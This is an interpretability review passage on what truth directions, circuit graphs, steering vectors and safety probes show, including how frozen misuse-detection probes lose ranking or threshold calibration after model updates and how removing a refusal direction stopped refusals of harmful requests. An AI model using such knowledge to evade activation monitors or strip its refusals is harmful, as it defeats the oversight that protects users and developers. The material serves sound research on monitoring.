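Researchers often report that a model has a direction for some property. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found one for truth in Llama 3.1 8B and in two post-trained versions of it. They showed each model four labelled statements and then a new one, and subtracted the average state at the last token for false statements from the average for true ones. Adding this difference could switch the model's answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE", so they tested causal role as well as direction. But they tested it at only one token of one kind of prompt, and "a direction for truth" suggests something that works wherever truth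 matters. Lampinen and colleagues' factuality direction reversed during some conversations, so this can't be assumed.

Claims about steering have a different weakness. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studies models that misbehave in many areas after fine-tuning on a narrow task. The researchers took the difference between the states of a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same prompts, and added it to the base model's states. If the base model then misbehaves, the added vector caused the misbehaviour. Attributing the misbehaviour to a feature also requires evidence that the model itself produces such a state, and that the state has the same effect at its usual strength. The difference between the two models' states may also combine many features.

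Du and colleagues also concluded that post-training develops new knowledge representations. They transplanted states between models while the models judged factual statements. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained models, but states from the post-trained models often failed in the base model. The transplants could also have failed because post-training had moved an old feature to a direction that the base model's later layers do not use. Ruling this out requires tracing the feature's lineage. Crosscoders can't simply replace that work, because their training can make an old feature look new. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) makes the opposite claim, that fine-tuning repurposes an existing representation. This claim also requires evidence of lineage, along with evidence that the causal role has changed.

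The table also includes the circuit graphs that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and the reuse of probes that Tsatsos tested in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026).

| Claim | Example | Criterion it needs | What the evidence tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The model has a direction for X" | Truth (Du and colleagues) | Same direction and causal role in all relevant contexts | Both, at one token of one kind of prompt | Other positions and contexts |
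| "This circuit contains these features" | A graph for a question about Copenhagen (Ameisen and colleagues) | Causal role and lineage, with each state producing the next as drawn | Firing patterns, predicted MLP outputs and some interventions | Steps in the model that the graph leaves out |
| "Steering this feature causes Y" | Misalignment (*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*) | Same causal role as a state the model produces itself | The effect of an added vector | Whether the state occurs naturally |
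| "Fine-tuning added this concept" | Factual knowledge (Du and colleagues) | Lineage, with no earlier vehicle for the concept | The causal role of transplanted states | Old features that moved |
| "This probe will go on detecting X" | Harmful requests (Tsatsos) | Same firing pattern along a fixed direction, relative to a fixed threshold | How well the scores rank two sets of prompts | The threshold, and later updates |

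### Circuit graphs

To draw a circuit, Ameisen and colleagues replace a model's MLPs with a transcoder, a network that reads the residual stream and predicts an MLP's output as a sum of a few learned directions. They call the transcoder's units features. In a per-layer transcoder, each feature helps to predict the output of one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, it reads the stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

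a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) lists that layer's feature activations, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero.

For a given prompt, researchers fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their actual values and add back the transcoder's errors, so that the simplified model reproduces the original output exactly. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, words of the prompt and the errors. Each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph, whose size is the source's activation times a weight. A feature that writes to ten layers is still a single node.

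Suppose the MLPs at layers 1, 2 and 3 add 2, 3 and 4 units along a direction for Copenhagen, and layers 2 and 3 each do so because they read what the previous layer wrote. A per-layer transcoder would represent this as a chain of three features. A cross-layer transcoder can use one feature at layer 1 that writes 2, 3 and 4 units to the three layers. Both predict the MLP outputs correctly. But if layer 2 were stopped from adding its 3 units, layer 3's contribution would shrink in the original model and stay at 4 in the cross-layer graph.

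With 10 million features in each kind of transcoder, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graphs and 3.7 in the per-layer ones. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a path of length 7 made up of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with features at layer 1.

Part of this shortening comes from the training objective. Its penalty uses the length of the single vector formed by joining a feature's decoder columns, which favours features that write to many layers. The penalty in Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoders instead adds up the lengths of the individual columns.

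Ameisen and colleagues caution that the cross-layer transcoder "has a different causal structure than the underlying model". In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other. The shorter cross-layer graph shows none of this. If the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph leaves out part of how the model reaches the answer. The per-layer graph can't prove that the model works this way, because it also describes a trained substitute. To find out, researchers have to intervene in the original model.

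To test their graphs, Ameisen and colleagues removed features and measured the effects on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. They also made the same changes to the original and simplified models. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. In their case studies, they usually altered several features at once and used the layer where the effect was largest. These results are good evidence about which groups of features influence an answer, but much weaker evidence that each arrow in a graph matches a step in the original model.

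Circuits can also leave out much of a behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the circuits interpreted in one study of SAE latents had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 would mean that the circuit alone performed the task as well as the whole model. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs also leave things out because they hold attention fixed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph traced its answer, "B", to features at that option but did not explain how the model had identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns.

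### What a probe needs after an update

Developers want to reuse probes because retraining takes labelled data and computation. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, point out that research on probes has already informed misuse detection in public versions of Google's Gemini, a reference to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Such a probe computes a score w · h + b and flags a request if the score reaches a threshold T. To go on working unchanged after an update, it needs the following to stay fixed:

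- The probe must read a token with the same role, which a new chat template can change.
- The entries of the residual stream must still correspond, as they usually do after fine-tuning but not between separately trained models.
- Harmful and harmless requests must still differ along w.
- The scores must keep roughly the same position and spread relative to T.
- The requests must resemble those on which the developer tested the probe.

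A probing claim doesn't rely on causal role, because the probe reads the state directly and can work even if no later layer uses the direction w.

The direction that best separates the two groups can also change. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which is harmless despite the word "kill". Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to an instruction-tuned successor and to a reasoning model fine-tuned on another model's outputs. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

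A simple model shows why such a turn can do little harm. If the scores of each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and the averages are d standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under the same assumptions, a turn by an angle θ reduces d to d cos θ. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to d = 1.81. After a turn of 30 degrees, d is 1.57 and the AUROC is 0.87. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88–98% of the separation available to a newly trained probe, more than the angles predicted. Some of the turn may have been in directions that the probe ignores.

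Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found much larger losses. Duan froze probes for harmfulness, high-stakes situations, private information and refusal-related prompts in two models, and counted how often an update lowered a probe's AUROC by at least 0.05. This happened in 1.9% of cases when the update only reduced the model's numerical precision, but in 43–54% of cases after fine-tuning. Across all updates, probes for private information were the most fragile, with drops this large in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for refusal-related probes. Newly trained probes recovered most of the lost performance, so the information had usually survived in a form that the old probe no longer detected well.

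Token position may explain part of the difference between these results. Tsatsos averaged the states at the last eight tokens of plain text, while Duan used only the last token of a chat-formatted prompt. Laubrock compared the two kinds of position when transferring probes that detect AI-written text between base and post-trained models. At the tokens of the text, the probes lost an average of at most 0.15 standard deviations of separation at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, they lost an average of 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Many of the text probes were so close to perfect that a small loss would not show, but even on the hardest texts the largest loss was 0.16. Tsatsos and Duan also used different models and updates, and Tsatsos chose the best layer for each probe, so position is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

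How well a probe transfers from a base model to its instruction-tuned version also depends on the property being probed. Du and colleagues' truth probes from the base model came within four percentage points of the Instruct model's own probes on six datasets, and sometimes did better. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reports that base-model probes often worked on instruction-tuned models for facts about countries, but in some cases did much worse for political figures and invented names.

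After a model update, a probe's old threshold can become unusable even if the probe still ranks requests well. Shire and Kim set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a publicly released update. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet no AUROC changed by more than 0.0058.

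This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average harmless score, so that 1% of harmless prompts reach it. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, about 15% of harmless prompts reach the threshold, but the order stays the same. Shire and Kim could estimate most changes from only the average and spread of the harmless scores. Their estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 57 of 63 further cases.

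A probe's ranking and its threshold need different repairs. Duan ran the same unlabelled texts through both versions of a model and used the results to align the new states with the old ones. This repaired the ranking in all 111 cases that needed it. Shire and Kim found that after alignment the share of harmless prompts flagged was often still far from 1%, but that resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts restored it. Alignment can also connect separately trained models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.966 for probes shared by four models through learned adapters, compared with 0.963 for each model's own probes. In that case, the claim that a probe carries over depends on the adapter as well as the probe.

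### Steering vectors after an update

A steering vector still works after a model is updated only if the updated model's later layers respond to it. Du and colleagues found that the Instruct model's later layers do respond to the base model's truth direction. Adding that direction to the Instruct model's states had an effect of 0.66 to 0.90, on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal of the answer, compared with 0.62 to 0.88 for the Instruct model's own direction.

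The refusal direction transferred less well. Du and colleagues removed refusal directions from the models' states on harmful requests and added them on harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of the Instruct model's replies that began with a refusal.

| Direction used | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model's own | 1% | 100% |
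| From the model with only supervised fine-tuning | 36% | 98% |
| From the base model | 95% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version is of limited use afterwards. But in the model with only supervised fine-tuning, adding the base model's direction made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests. Removing it had no effect on refusals of harmful requests, which stayed at 99%. Later layers could therefore respond to the old direction even though the model did not need it to refuse. If researchers had run only one of these tests, their conclusion about whether the direction had survived would probably have depended on which one they chose. Du and colleagues also added each vector at its original length, so a shorter base vector could partly explain the weak effect in the Instruct model.

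Other steering vectors keep part of their effect when transferred to a related model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tested vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning. Base models improved 28–74% as much with vectors from related models as with their own.

### One criterion or several

One response to these mismatches is to treat causal role as basic and the other criteria as evidence for it. Joshi and colleagues provide the main argument for this view, though they do not propose a rule for counting features. When researchers say that features control, mediate or compute things, they are making claims about what would change under an intervention. The other criteria seem to matter because they help to predict such effects. Rotating a model's whole residual stream and adjusting the weights to match changes every direction, but it would be odd to say that the model has acquired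 new features.

Anyone who identifies states by their effects has to say which effects count, and the answer will depend on what the researcher wants to know. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet, because only one is magnetised. Similarly, two states may have the same effects in every test so far and differ in the next one. If sameness required identical effects, hardly any feature could persist from layer 10 to layer 20, since a change at layer 20 has fewer layers left to pass through. Probes are a further problem because they can detect a property through a state that the model never uses.

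Williams and colleagues conclude more generally that no single way of dividing up a network is correct for every purpose. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without treating one level as the real one. The evidence on reuse supports this approach, since a direction that has rotated by 30 degrees may be similar enough for probing but too different for steering.

One objection is that researchers could choose whichever criterion their results satisfy. They can avoid this by stating the criterion before the experiment. Explaining how results under different criteria fit together is harder. In biology, an account of ion channels helps to explain how a neuron fires, so the two levels support each other. But the two Copenhagen graphs make conflicting predictions about whether blocking a contribution at one layer would change the next, and at most one of them can be correct, even if their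 criteria suit different questions.

A more sceptical view is that a model has no determinate number of features. Ameisen and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for it. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to have more specific features. Researchers group related features by hand to get a simpler graph. The sceptic infers that there is a definite number of features that make the model say "during" only once we choose a dictionary and a way of grouping its entries. This problem would remain even if we knew every weight, unlike much of Mace's uncertainty about vehicles in the brain.

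Even if the total is unclear, some judgements of sameness are clear. There may be no exact number of mountains in the Alps, but Mont Blanc and the Matterhorn are certainly two different mountains. The "during" result also shows only that the transcoder had no feature common to all twelve prompts. The model's output matrix has one row for that word, and a final state gives "during" a high score only if, after normalisation, it has a large component along that row. All twelve prompts therefore share a direction at the last layer, whatever the size of the dictionary. The sceptic has a stronger case in the middle layers, where the architecture does not single out a direction for each word.
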